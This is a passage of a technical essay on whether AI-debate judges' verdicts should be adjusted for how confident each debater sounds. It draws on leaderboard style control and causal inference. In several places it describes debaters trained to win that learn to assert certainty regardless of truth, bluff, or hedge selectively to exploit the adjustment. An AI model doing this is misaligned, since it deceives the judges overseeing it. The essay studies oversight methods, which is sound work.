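# Adjusting judge verdicts for expressed confidence when confidence is evidence of correctness

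## What does it mean to adjust a verdict for confidence?

Adjusting a verdict for confidence means estimating how much a judge's choice between two arguments depended on how sure each side sounded, and subtracting that effect. Evaluators of language models already make the same adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The subtraction makes sense if sounding sure has nothing to do with being right. But if the more confident side is right more often, some of what the evaluator subtracts is evidence, and the adjusted verdict can be worse than the raw one.

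The setting is usually a debate, which AI safety researchers have proposed as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads both sides and gives a verdict (V), which is either a choice of answer or the probability that a given answer is right. The judge usually couldn't answer the question alone, perhaps because only the debaters have read a long document. Researchers hope that comparing two arguments is easier than finding the answer, since each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. They test this on questions with a gold label, a trusted record of the correct answer, which they keep from the judge.

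Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a lease allows a tenant to leave early. One writes that clause 14 certainly allows it, and the other writes that it doesn't think clause 14 covers this case. A judge who hasn't seen the lease has little evidence besides the wording, and a debater can write "certainly" without any evidence. So evaluators fear that assertive wording wins debates by itself. Training could make this worse, because a debater rewarded for winning may learn to write "certainly" every time, whether or not it is right.

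### What counts as sounding confident

Expressed confidence (C) is the degree of certainty an argument states or conveys. The easiest form to handle is a number, such as "90% sure". Epistemic markers, such as "certainly", "probably" and "I am not sure", state a degree of certainty in words, so an evaluator has to assign them numbers before using them in a statistical model. Tone is vaguer than either. Short, flat sentences and a brisk dismissal of the other side suggest certainty without stating it, and somebody (often another language model) has to rate that impression.

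Hedges need extra care because some of them change the claim. "Most leases allow early exit" is a weaker claim than "all leases allow early exit" and more likely to be true, so a judge who prefers it may just be reading carefully. "I think all leases allow early exit" makes the stronger claim with less certainty. A feature that counts hedging words will treat "most" and "I think" alike, so subtracting its effect also subtracts part of what the debaters claimed. Many words can be read either way. "The drug may cause nausea" could mean that some patients get nausea, or that the writer doesn't know whether any do.

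An arguer's expressed confidence partly reflects its credence (K), the probability it gives to its own claim, whether or not it says so. The rest is assertiveness (A), which comes from habit, training or strategy. An evaluator would like to remove the assertiveness and keep whatever the wording reveals about credence, but the judge sees only the two combined.

An arguer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can be useful to a judge even when it is poorly calibrated. A debater that says 99% on claims of which 80% are right, and 70% on claims of which 55% are right, is badly overconfident, and a judge who took its numbers at face value would trust it too much. But a judge who knew its record could still tell that its 99% claims are more likely to be right than its 70% claims.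 A debater that says 65% about everything and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the judge decide which of its claims to trust.

### The regression behind style adjustment

The machinery for the subtraction comes from chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced it. The votes feed a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, which gives each competitor a strength β and sets

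P(model 1 beats model 2) = sigmoid(β₁ − β₂), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the strengths. Each vote becomes a row X with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, and the software finds the strengths β that make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

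In August 2024 the site's operators added a style adjustment, which they set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (LMSYS is the research organisation where the site began). The regression became

P(left model wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ),

where Z holds the differences in style between the two answers and γ holds the weight of each difference. There were four features: the length of the answer in tokens (word pieces), and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each one LMSYS took the difference between the answers, divided it by their sum and normalised the result. The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens come out about 0.02 apart before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens come out 0.33 apart, though the raw gap is 20 tokens both times.

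Length had a much larger effect than the formatting features. Its coefficient was 0.249, so a one-unit increase in the normalised length difference would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 56%. No formatting feature had a coefficient above 0.031. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the overall ranking, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

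LMSYS called the analysis "still observational" and said that a correlation between length and substantive quality might be an unobserved confounder, something outside the regression that distorts the estimate. It gave the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to style.

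*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the other early method a few months before. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the model's win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. This made the benchmark much harder to game. Before the correction, telling one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%; afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

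Dubois and colleagues describe length as an "undesirable" mediator, a mediator being a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The regression can't establish the undesirable part. Both regressions predict preferences, and neither includes a record of which answer was correct, so the decision that a feature deserves no weight comes from the evaluator. (Whether confidence is a mediator or a confounder takes a causal graph to sort out.)

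### Does anyone control for confidence now?

Arena still adjusts for style. Its *FAQ* describes the extra features as part of its current method, and the company, formerly LMArena, has released the code that fits them. Neither source lists the style features in use today. The latest documented additions, in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), date from May 2026 and are unrelated to tone. Arena had started turning some ordinary chats into battles, and it found that voters in them favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had just been talking to. It added a feature for each bias. The left-right correction carries little risk, because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality.

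The closest a leaderboard has come to controlling for confidence is Sentiment Control, an extension that Arena published in 2025. It added an emoji count and a tone rating, for which a Gemini model graded answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which supports the general worry about presentation, since the neutral grade covered calm, factual writing. But an answer can be certain without being cheerful, as in "This is definitely wrong", or cheerful without being certain, as in "what a lovely idea, it might even work!" Arena also warned that positive tone and answer quality might be correlated.

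Two other published regressions also leave out confidence. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges with human ones using 47 candidate features, including sentiment, subjectivity and counts of words like "however", but none that meas ​ures hedging or stated certainty. A blog post by Liu (2026) does include a hedging score, as one of 11 text features in a regression on 98,000 Arena battles. Together, the features predicted the winner somewhat better than chance (an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing), but Liu doesn't report the coefficient on hedging, and the data have no gold labels.

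No published leaderboard appears to use expressed confidence or hedging as a covariate. These leaderboards all cover chat comparisons, so they don't show whether debate researchers have tried it.

Scale's control for loading time has the same problem that a confidence control would have. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale guessed that they read the wait as a sign of careful thought. They would sometimes have been right, because the "thinking" versions of Claude models, which respond more slowly because they spend extra computation before answering, did beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. Some of that drop may fairly correct for a preference about waiting, and some may penalize the model for its extra computation, but the ranking doesn't separate the two.

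### Putting confidence into the regression

Adding confidence takes one more term. Score each argument's expressed confidence on some scale, take the gap between the debaters, and write the log-odds of the verdict (the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks debater 1) as

log-odds = (β₁ − β₂) + Zγ + w(C₁ − C₂).

Here w is the judge's weight, the change in the judge's log-odds for each unit of confidence gap with content held fixed. Holding content fixed is hard because average debater strength and a few style counts capture little of the content of a particular argument. So if confident arguments also tend to be better argued, the fitted w will be too high. LMSYS had the same concern about length.

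To adjust a verdict, the evaluator sets the confidence gap between the debaters to zero. Suppose the judge gives debater 1 an 80% chance of being right, debater 1 sounds two units more confident than debater 2, and each unit adds w = 0.5 to the judge's log-odds for debater 1. The raw log-odds are 1.39. Subtracting the 2 × 0.5 = 1 that came from confidence leaves 0.39, or about a 60% chance that debater 1 is right.

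Now suppose that gold labels from many similar past debates show that the debater in this position was right 70% of the time. Confidence had raised the judge's verdict 10 points too far, but the adjustment subtracted 20. This is over-adjustment, which means removing more than the unwarranted part of confidence's effect on verdicts, so that valid evidence is lost. How much of the effect to keep depends on the warranted weight (λ), which is the change in the log-odds of being right for each unit of confidence gap, given the content the judge has already assessed.

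Debaters could also exploit the adjustment by hedging only where they expect to lose, so that the correction cancels their losses. Dubois and colleagues saw the equivalent risk with length. A developer could shorten the answers on which a model does badly, so that the poor results coincide with short answers and the correction cancels them. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this.

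### Three things an evaluator may want

The 60% in that example is valid, but it measures something different from the 70%. Evaluators may want either one, or something else.

Often the evaluator wants to know which argument is right. This is normally the point of a debate, since somebody will act on the answer. The best available answer is then 70%, and the evaluator should weigh every cue, including wording, by how much it helps predict the gold label.

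An evaluator may instead want to know which debater is stronger, which means estimating β. That takes many debates, and the one in the example would hardly change the estimate. Whether confidence should count as part of a debater's strength is also less clear than it looks. A debater that is confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong has a real skill, and a regression that removes the effect of confidence can remove some of the credit for that skill.

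The evaluator may instead want to know which side would have won if both had sounded equally confident. Dubois and colleagues asked the same counterfactual question about length. If the regression is sound, the answer here is 60%. The question is reasonable when studying the judge, but the answer is also an estimate of who is right only if confidence carries no information beyond the content.

An adjustment can serve one of these purposes and fail another, as length control seems to have done. It improved AlpacaEval's ranking of models, measured by correlation with Chatbot Arena, but it could overshoot badly on particular sets of answers. In a comparison from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human evaluators preferred a set of quality-enhanced GPT-4 answers 66.7% of the time. The raw judge's figure was 70.2% and the length-controlled figure was 49.4%, so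 the correction was several times larger than the error it was meant to fix. This doesn't show that the correction discarded evidence of correctness, because the benchmark is human preference, and humans may like length for bad reasons too.

Even the direction of a judge's error can be uncertain. When Maia Polo and colleagues compared judges answer by answer, all six model judges gave length less credit than humans did, the opposite of what length control assumes. They attribute the disagreement to Dubois and colleagues working with whole models rather than single answers. They recommend correcting a judge relative to human preferences, because removing a feature that humans and model judges both value could widen the gap between them. If the target is correctness, the same reasoning supports measuring how often the more confident debater is right before subtracting any credit for confidence.

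## Is confidence a confounder or a mediator?

A confounder is a common cause of the two things an analyst wants to relate. Age makes people more likely to need reading glasses and to have a heart attack, so a study that ignored age would find that reading glasses are associated with heart attacks. Controlling for age removes that association. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another, so controlling for it removes part of the effect. A regression adjusts for both in the same way, because its data don't record what caused what.

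Expressed confidence is a mediator between correctness and the verdict. It could be a confounder only if expressing confidence affected whether the answer was correct, and writing "certainly" in an answer about a lease doesn't change what the lease says. Confidence can play a different role in other comparisons, so it helps to draw the causal graph.

### Building the graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second, and a missing arrow means that it doesn't. Correctness (T) is 1 if an arguer's claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. An arguer that reads the lease and finds that clause 14 allows early exit will have a higher credence (K) in that claim than one that searches and finds nothing. Higher credence usually leads to more confident wording (C), which affects the verdict (V).

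Confident wording also comes from assertiveness (A), so the graph needs an arrow from A to C. And correctness can reach the judge without any help from tone, since a right claim is usually easier to support with quotations and harder to rebut. That gives three paths into the verdict:

- T → K → C → V, the earned path, where confidence reflects what the arguer believes
- A → C → V, the unearned path
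- T → content → V, the path through the argument itself

An evaluator who subtracts the effect of C, or compares only arguments that sound equally sure, removes both the earned and unearned paths, because both include the arrow from C to V. If a confident argument had an advantage of 1.0 in log-odds, with 0.6 from credence and 0.4 from habit, full adjustment would remove all of it. To keep the 0.6, the evaluator needs information about K or A besides the wording.

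Confidence plays a different role if a researcher wants to know how strongly the judge responds to content. Correct claims tend to have better content and more confident wording, so the raw association between content and verdicts includes some of the effect of wording. Controlling for confidence removes that part. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, analyze a graph with this structure and classify the control as good. Correctness is the common cause, but controlling for confidence still blocks the noncausal path between content and verdicts.

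So the same control can be right for a study of how the judge reads answers but wrong for a study of how accurate its verdicts are. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator but also refer to "length confounders".

### Over-adjustment in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use the term "overadjustment bias" for controlling away part of the effect they want to measure. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define it as control for an intermediate variable on a causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a "descending proxy", which is something the intermediate variable causes. Here the exposure is correctness, the outcome is the verdict, and confidence is the intermediate variable, or mediator. This definition is broader than the sense of over-adjustment used so far, because it covers any control for a mediator when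 the target is the total effect, even if some of the mediator's influence is unwarranted.

Schisterman and colleagues give an example using about 10 million US births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days as other babies. When the researchers stratified by birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. They think this is probably because smoking impairs growth in the womb, and poor growth both lowers birth weight and raises the risk of death. If so, birth weight is a descending proxy for growth, and controlling for it hides some of the harm of smoking.

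Controlling for a real confounder might also produce a fall from 2.49 to 2.03. Schisterman and colleagues say that the data alone can't identify the causal relationships. Likewise, if correctness seems to matter less to a debate judge once confidence enters the regression, that doesn't show that confidence was distorting the estimate.

In logistic regression, adding a control can change the coefficient on a cause even when the control is unrelated to that cause. Suppose being right adds 2 to a claim's log-odds of acceptance, whether the arguer sounds confident or hesitant. Acceptance rises from 50% to 88% for confident arguments and from 12% to 50% for hesitant ones. If both kinds are equally common among right and wrong claims, confidence neither confounds nor mediates the effect of correctness. But in the pooled data, acceptance rises from 31% to 69%, a change of only 1.6 in log-odds. Adding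 confidence to the regression would therefore move the coefficient from 1.6 to 2 even though there is no bias to correct.

Evaluators will usually have a rough measure of confidence, such as a count of hedging words. This measure is a descending proxy, meaning a variable affected by the mediator, so controlling for it removes only part of the mediated effect. In the linear model that Schisterman and colleagues use, the share of that effect that remains is 1/(1 + b²), where b is how many units the proxy rises for each unit of the mediator, and the mediator and proxy each have random variation with variance 1. With b = 1, half the effect remains, and with b = 3, a tenth does. Controlling for a poor confidence score therefore discards less evidence of correctness than controlling for a good one, but it also leaves more of confidence's unearned influence on the verdict.

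Controlling for a *cause* of the mediator is much safer. Schisterman and colleagues call this an ascending proxy and show that adjusting for it leaves the effect of the exposure intact. In the debate graph, assertiveness is a cause of confidence, and it has no arrow from correctness. An evaluator who could measure assertiveness directly could hold it fixed and leave the earned path open. (The graph may be too generous here, because training a debater to win could make it bolder and more often right at the same time.)

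### Bad controls and proxy controls

The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a variable a "bad control" when it is itself an outcome of the cause under study. Cinelli and colleagues quote their remark that bad controls "might just as well be dependent variables too."

The usual example is about wages. Suppose a lottery decides who goes to college, and a researcher wants to know how much college raises pay. College helps people get white-collar jobs, which pay more, so comparing graduates with non-graduates only within white-collar jobs leaves out that benefit. It also compares different kinds of people. Someone who gets a white-collar job without a degree is probably unusually able and would have earned well anyway, so the comparison may understate even the part of the benefit that has nothing to do with occupation.

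Proxy control is a more forgivable mistake. Without a lottery, abler people may get more schooling, so the researcher wants to control for the ability people had before schooling began. But the only measure available is a test taken afterwards, and schooling has raised the scores. Controlling for the score removes part of schooling's effect on wages from the estimate, while leaving it out mixes in the effect of ability. If ability raises wages and goes with more schooling, the true effect of schooling lies between the two estimates.

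Style adjustment for confidence is close to proxy control. The evaluator wants to control for assertiveness but only has expressed confidence, which correctness also raises by raising credence. In the earlier example, the best answer (70%) lay between the raw verdict (80%) and the adjusted one (60%). The best answer falls between them only when confidence carries some evidence and the judge gives it too much weight. If the judge gives confidence too little weight, the raw verdict needs to move the other way, so any subtraction makes it worse.

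### What equal confidence hides

Confidence (C) is also a collider, a variable caused by two others, because credence and assertiveness both raise it. Among arguments that sound equally sure, those from more assertive arguers therefore tend to have less credence behind them. Controlling for C creates this association even if credence and assertiveness are unrelated overall.

Suppose two debaters each make 100 claims, and 60 of each debater's claims are right. They are equally good at telling their right claims from their wrong ones, but the bold debater needs less evidence than the cautious one before it writes "certainly". The cautious debater writes it on 55 claims and is right on 45 of them (82%). The bold debater writes it on 82 claims and is right on 57 of them (70%). On the claims they hedge, the cautious debater is right on 15 of 45 (33%) and the bold one on 3 of 18 (17%). The bold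 debater looks worse at both levels of confidence, though the two are equally accurate overall.

A judge who knew these habits should trust the bold debater's "certainly" less. But a leaderboard that controls for confidence compares debaters at equal confidence, where the bold debater's claims are more often wrong and so tend to have weaker content. It will therefore underestimate the bold debater's strength. Without the control, the bold debater's tone would raise its estimated strength, so neither regression shows that the debaters are tied.

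A well-known puzzle about birth weight may have the same cause. Smokers' babies have higher mortality overall than non-smokers' babies, but lower mortality among babies with low birth weight. Cinelli and colleagues give a plausible explanation. If a non-smoker's baby is very small, something other than smoking must have made it small, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

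Hidden causes can produce this bias in debates as well. Fluent writing might make an argument sound more confident and also win votes by making it easier to follow. At equal confidence, right claims would then tend to be less fluent than wrong ones, because some of their confidence came from credence. Cinelli and colleagues give the formula for a linear version. If correctness affects the verdict only through confidence, and every arrow has a strength of 0.5 in standard-deviation units, the total effect of correctness is 0.25 and its direct effect is zero. A regression that controls for confidence gives −0.17, which would wrongly suggest that the judge prefers wrong answers.

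### The defence of full adjustment

An evaluator can accept all of this and still want to remove the whole effect of confidence, because the question may be about a direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, sets out the definitions. The total effect compares outcomes when the cause changes and everything downstream changes with it. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a chosen value. In symbols, for confidence fixed at c, it is

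E[V | do(T = 1), do(C = c)] − E[V | do(T = 0), do(C = c)],

where E is an average and "do" means setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it.

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause is switched on but the mediator keeps the value it would have had with the cause off. Robins and Greenland defined this in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays off but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the cause on. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed can't disable the direct path from cause to outcome.

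These can differ a lot. Suppose a judge pays attention to content only when the arguer sounds confident. It accepts 90% of correct claims and 60% of wrong claims from confident arguers, and 50% of both from hesitant ones. Arguers sound confident on 80% of their correct claims and 40% of their wrong ones, and there are no hidden common causes.

| Effect of correctness | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
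| Total | Right and wrong claims, each with its usual confidence | 82% − 54% = 28 points |
| Controlled direct, confident | Right and wrong claims, all confident | 90% − 60% = 30 points |
| Controlled direct, hesitant | Right and wrong claims, all hesitant | 50% − 50% = 0 points |
| Natural direct | Right and wrong claims, all with the confidence usual for wrong ones | 66% − 54% = 12 points |
| Natural indirect | Wrong claims with the confidence usual for right ones, and wrong claims as they are | 58% − 54% = 4 points |

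The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 16 points, and the other 12 points of the total come from the combination of good content and a confident tone. The two effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in a linear model. The result also depends on which level of confidence the evaluator picks, since "equal confidence" could mean two certain arguments or two hesitant ones. A regression that sets the confidence gap to zero and has no interaction term between confidence and content assumes that this level doesn't affect the log-odds.

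Still, there are legitimate reasons to estimate the controlled direct effect. Discrimination law uses a similar comparison. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if only the employee's race, age or sex had been different. Past differences in schooling or experience may have affected who was hired, but they aren't the employer's conduct. Similarly, an evaluator auditing a judge can reasonably ask how it treats right and wrong arguments that sound equally confident.

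Direct effects may also be more stable than total effects when conditions change. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, while its direct biological effect should be similar everywhere. Likewise, the link between confidence and correctness could vary between debaters while a judge's response to content might stay the same. Dubois and colleagues have a similar worry about length, which may predict preferences at first but stop doing so as developers optimize for the benchmark.

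Some of the evidence against length control also looks weaker once the two questions are separated. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* includes human comparisons against reference answers of matched length. These comparisons come closer to testing the equal-length question directly.

| Type of GPT-4 answer | Human win rate, original references | Length-controlled estimate | Human win rate, length-matched references |
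|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled estimate is closer to the matched human figure in every row. On quality-enhanced answers, the gap shrinks from about 17 points to 9.5. So part of the apparent error came from comparing an equal-length estimate with preferences at unequal lengths. The matched references are different answers and may differ in more than length, so the comparison is imperfect.

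To estimate the equal-style verdict, an evaluator needs to see each debater at different levels of confidence, a requirement statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for length, where AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model has given both long and short answers. One model in that paper wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average than the model it was trained from, and the paper warns that the model's length-controlled score may therefore be inaccurate. It suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers. Similarly, a debater that always writes "certainly" would need to be prompted for less confident arguments, since otherwise the regression would be extrapolating to how they would have fared.

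Dubois and colleagues show how wrong such a guess can be. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but length control without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%, because the regression predicted full-length performance from the few answers left intact. Penalizing the length coefficient reduced it to 12.2%.

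### Why the equal-style verdict doesn't say who is right

Even if the evaluator estimates the controlled direct effect perfectly, somebody who has to act on the debate still needs the probability that a claim is right given everything the judge has seen:

P(T = 1 | content, C).

Confidence can be dropped from this probability only if the path from T through K to C adds no information once the content is known. That could happen if the debater put everything it knew into its argument and the judge understood all of it, or if training made the debater equally assertive about everything, so that its wording no longer reflected its credence. Neither is safe to assume. For instance, a short argument about a long lease will leave out most of the lease.

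When two arguments have equally convincing content but one sounds certain and the other hesitant, the equal-style verdict is 50%. If the certain side wins 65% of such pairs according to gold labels, 65% is the better answer for the tenant deciding whether to move out. Similarly, a company can pass a discrimination audit without knowing which applicant would do the job best.

### Who decides which paths are legitimate

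The same choice between paths arises in research on fairness in machine learning. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a lower share of female applicants than male applicants, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate. The adjusted rate is the right measure of fairness only if department choice is an acceptable way for gender to affect admission.

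*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) makes the choice explicit. It calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, as many people would say of department choice. It calls a variable a "proxy" if the analyst thinks it should not affect the decision, such as a name that indicates race. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. Under the "benevolent" viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

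Evaluators of debates divide similarly. One who trusts only content will treat confidence as a proxy and remove its whole effect. Another may accept confidence as a normal way for knowledge to reach a judge and object only to assertiveness, so the two can disagree about the adjustment even when they agree on the entire causal graph.

More data of the same kind may not help. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether the best predictor discriminates, even after the analyst has labelled the resolving variables. Their proof uses two graphs that generate identical data. In one, the protected attribute affects the outcome only through a resolving variable, and the best predictor uses that variable. In the other, the best predictor uses the attribute directly but gives the same scores. The data match only when the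 relationships in the graphs are precisely balanced, and under stronger assumptions the data can sometimes settle the question. Similarly, a debate judge who infers knowledge from a firm tone could give the same verdicts as one who just likes a firm tone.

Kilbertus and colleagues also warn against "regressed out" features, which an analyst makes by subtracting the part of a feature that an unwanted variable predicts. If the feature and the unwanted variable share a cause, that part includes more than the variable's own effect. Correctness is a shared cause of confidence and content, so regressing verdicts on confidence alone would attribute some of the content's influence to confidence. The adjustment would then subtract too much, even for an evaluator who wants to remove the entire effect of confidence.

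An evaluator who only wants to find the right answer doesn't have to settle which paths are legitimate. P(T = 1 | content, C) is an ordinary probability, and the evaluator can use gold labels to measure how much confidence improves the prediction without knowing why. The evaluator may still have reasons to exclude confidence when it predicts correctness, for example if the human arguers come from groups with different habits of assertive speech. Excluding it gives up some accuracy for fairness, and the evaluator should know how much accuracy is lost.

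## How much valid evidence does full adjustment discard?

The answer depends on two weights. Let d be the confidence gap between the debaters, C₁ − C₂, and let s be the log-odds that debater 1 is right given only the content the judge has assessed. Taking the gap into account as well, the best estimate is

log-odds that debater 1 is right = s + λd,

where λ is the warranted weight. The judge actually uses s + wd. Full adjustment replaces w with 0 and leaves s alone. The right adjustment replaces w with λ, which means subtracting (w − λ)d from the judge's log-odds instead of wd.

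In the earlier example, w was 0.5 and the gap was two units. Debater 1's chance of being correct was 60% after full adjustment, but 70% based on gold labels. This implies a λ of about 0.22, so a little under half of confidence's effect on the verdict was evidence. Full adjustment would have been right only if λ were zero. If λ were negative, because confident debaters were wrong more often, the evaluator would have to go beyond full adjustment and count confidence against the speaker.

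### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the right debater sounds confident in 80% of debates and the wrong one in 50%. Assume too that each debater's tone depends only on whether it is right, not on the other debater's tone or on how convincing its content looks to the judge.

Suppose only debater 1 sounds confident. If debater 1 is right, the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because the right debater must sound confident and the wrong one hesitant. If debater 2 is right, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The judge should therefore multiply the odds on debater 1 by the likelihood ratio, 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. With a gap of one unit, λ is ln 4, or about 1.39. When both debaters sound confident, or neither does, tone is not evidence for either side.

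If the content favours debater 2 by 3 to 2 and confidence favours debater 1 by 4 to 1, the odds on debater 1 are 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so debater 1 is right with probability 8/11, or 73%. Full adjustment removes the confidence evidence and picks debater 2.

Suppose the judge overrates confidence and multiplies by 9 instead of 4, so that w is about 2.20. The judge then gives debater 1 an 86% chance, which is too high, but still picks the side more likely to be right. The judge picks the wrong side only when the content favours the hesitant debater by between 4:1 and 9:1, whereas full adjustment does so when the content favours that debater by between 1:1 and 4:1.

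The accuracy each policy loses depends on how strong the content usually is. The table assumes that content favours one side by the same ratio in every debate and favours the right side as often as that ratio implies.

| Strength of content | Full adjustment (weight 0) | Right adjustment (ratio of 4) | Unadjusted judge (ratio of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 3:2 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
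| 3:1 | 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 6:1 | 86% | 86% | 83% |
| 12:1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

In the top row, the content is useless. Half of the debates have one confident side, which is right 80% of the time, and the judge has to guess in the other half. Confidence alone raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, and full adjustment loses all 15 points. The unadjusted judge loses at most 5 points, when the content favours one side by just under 9:1. With strong content, the unadjusted judge can do worse than the fully adjusted one. This happens at 6:1, where the unadjusted judge follows a confident tone against evidence that should have outweighed it.

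The comparison is simpler for a judge that states probabilities. The unadjusted log-odds are off by |w − λ| per unit of gap, and the fully adjusted log-odds are off by |λ|. If λ is positive, the unadjusted verdict is closer to the truth whenever w is between 0 and 2λ. In this example, removing confidence entirely is the smaller error only if the judge multiplies the odds by more than 16. When the content is uninformative and only one side is confident, the true probability is 80%, the judge's is 90%, and the adjusted one is 50%.

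### The linear version

Some analyses treat the verdict as a score for each argument and assume that causes add up. Let T be 1 for a right argument and 0 for a wrong one, and let

V = aT + bC and C = δT + A.

Here a is the effect of correctness that reaches the judge through content, b is the judge's weight on confidence in score units, and δ is how much more confident right arguments sound. A is assertiveness, unrelated to correctness. Substituting the second equation into the first gives V = (a + bδ)T + bA. Removing confidence's effect leaves aT, so the share of correctness's effect that full adjustment removes is

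bδ / (a + bδ).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, the mediated share is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Dubois and colleagues set out to remove the corresponding part for length. If δ is zero, adjustment removes nothing that depends on correctness.

Full adjustment removes 23% of correctness's effect, but it also removes bA, the part of the score that comes from assertiveness alone, so it can make verdicts more or less accurate. Suppose the judge picks the argument with the higher score, and its reading of the content adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. If assertiveness also has a standard deviation of 1, adjustment lowers the judge's accuracy from 79% to 76%. If assertiveness has a standard deviation of 2, adjustment raises accuracy from 74% to 76%, even though it removes the same 23% of correctness's effect.

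The best weight is above zero in both cases. Accuracy peaks at b = 0.6 when assertiveness varies little and at b = 0.15 when it varies a lot. At b = 0.15, the judge would be right 77% of the time, slightly more often than with full adjustment.

### A real gap and a bluff

The same adjustment can also hide or reveal a difference in skill. Suppose two debaters, X and Y, separately answer the same 100 questions. X is right on 90 and Y on 60, and each sounds confident only when it is right. A judge who can't assess the content votes for the more confident answer and tosses a coin when both sound alike. If their mistakes are unrelated, X alone sounds confident on 36 questions and Y alone on 6, and they split the votes on the other 58. X wins 65% of the votes, which correctly ranks X above Y.

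An evaluator who controls for confidence compares the two on questions where they sound equally confident. On those questions, both are right when they sound confident and wrong when they hesitate, so the adjusted comparison is a tie. Giving the judge some ability to assess content wouldn't help, because the two don't differ in correctness at equal confidence.

In another case, X is right on 75 questions and sounds confident only on those, while Y is still right on 60 but sounds confident on all 100. The same judge now gives Y every question on which X hesitates and half of the rest, so Y wins 62.5% of the votes despite being less accurate. Controlling for confidence removes Y's advantage. If the judge can assess content even a little, the adjusted comparison puts X ahead, because X is right on all 75 questions where both sound confident and Y is right on only 45.

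So full adjustment is a reasonable defence when one debater bluffs and the other doesn't. Even then, X's tone contains evidence about individual answers. A judge who knew both records would give Y's tone no weight, follow X whenever X sounded confident and Y whenever X hesitated, and be right on 90 of the 100 questions. Using a single λ for every debater averages over such differences, so it can be right for a pool of debaters but badly wrong for one of them.

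### Why λ depends on what the judge has checked

The marginal validity of confidence is how often confident arguments turn out to be right. λ measures its conditional validity, which is how much evidence of correctness confidence adds once the judge has assessed the content. The two can differ greatly. If a judge can check every step of an argument, λ may be close to zero even though confident arguments are right much more often than hesitant ones, and full adjustment then discards almost no valid evidence.

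Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, makes the same point about expertise. A famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener reasonably trusts the geologist far more. Then both present full technical cases, equally good, with references that check out. The geologist now has at best a minor advantage. In symbols,

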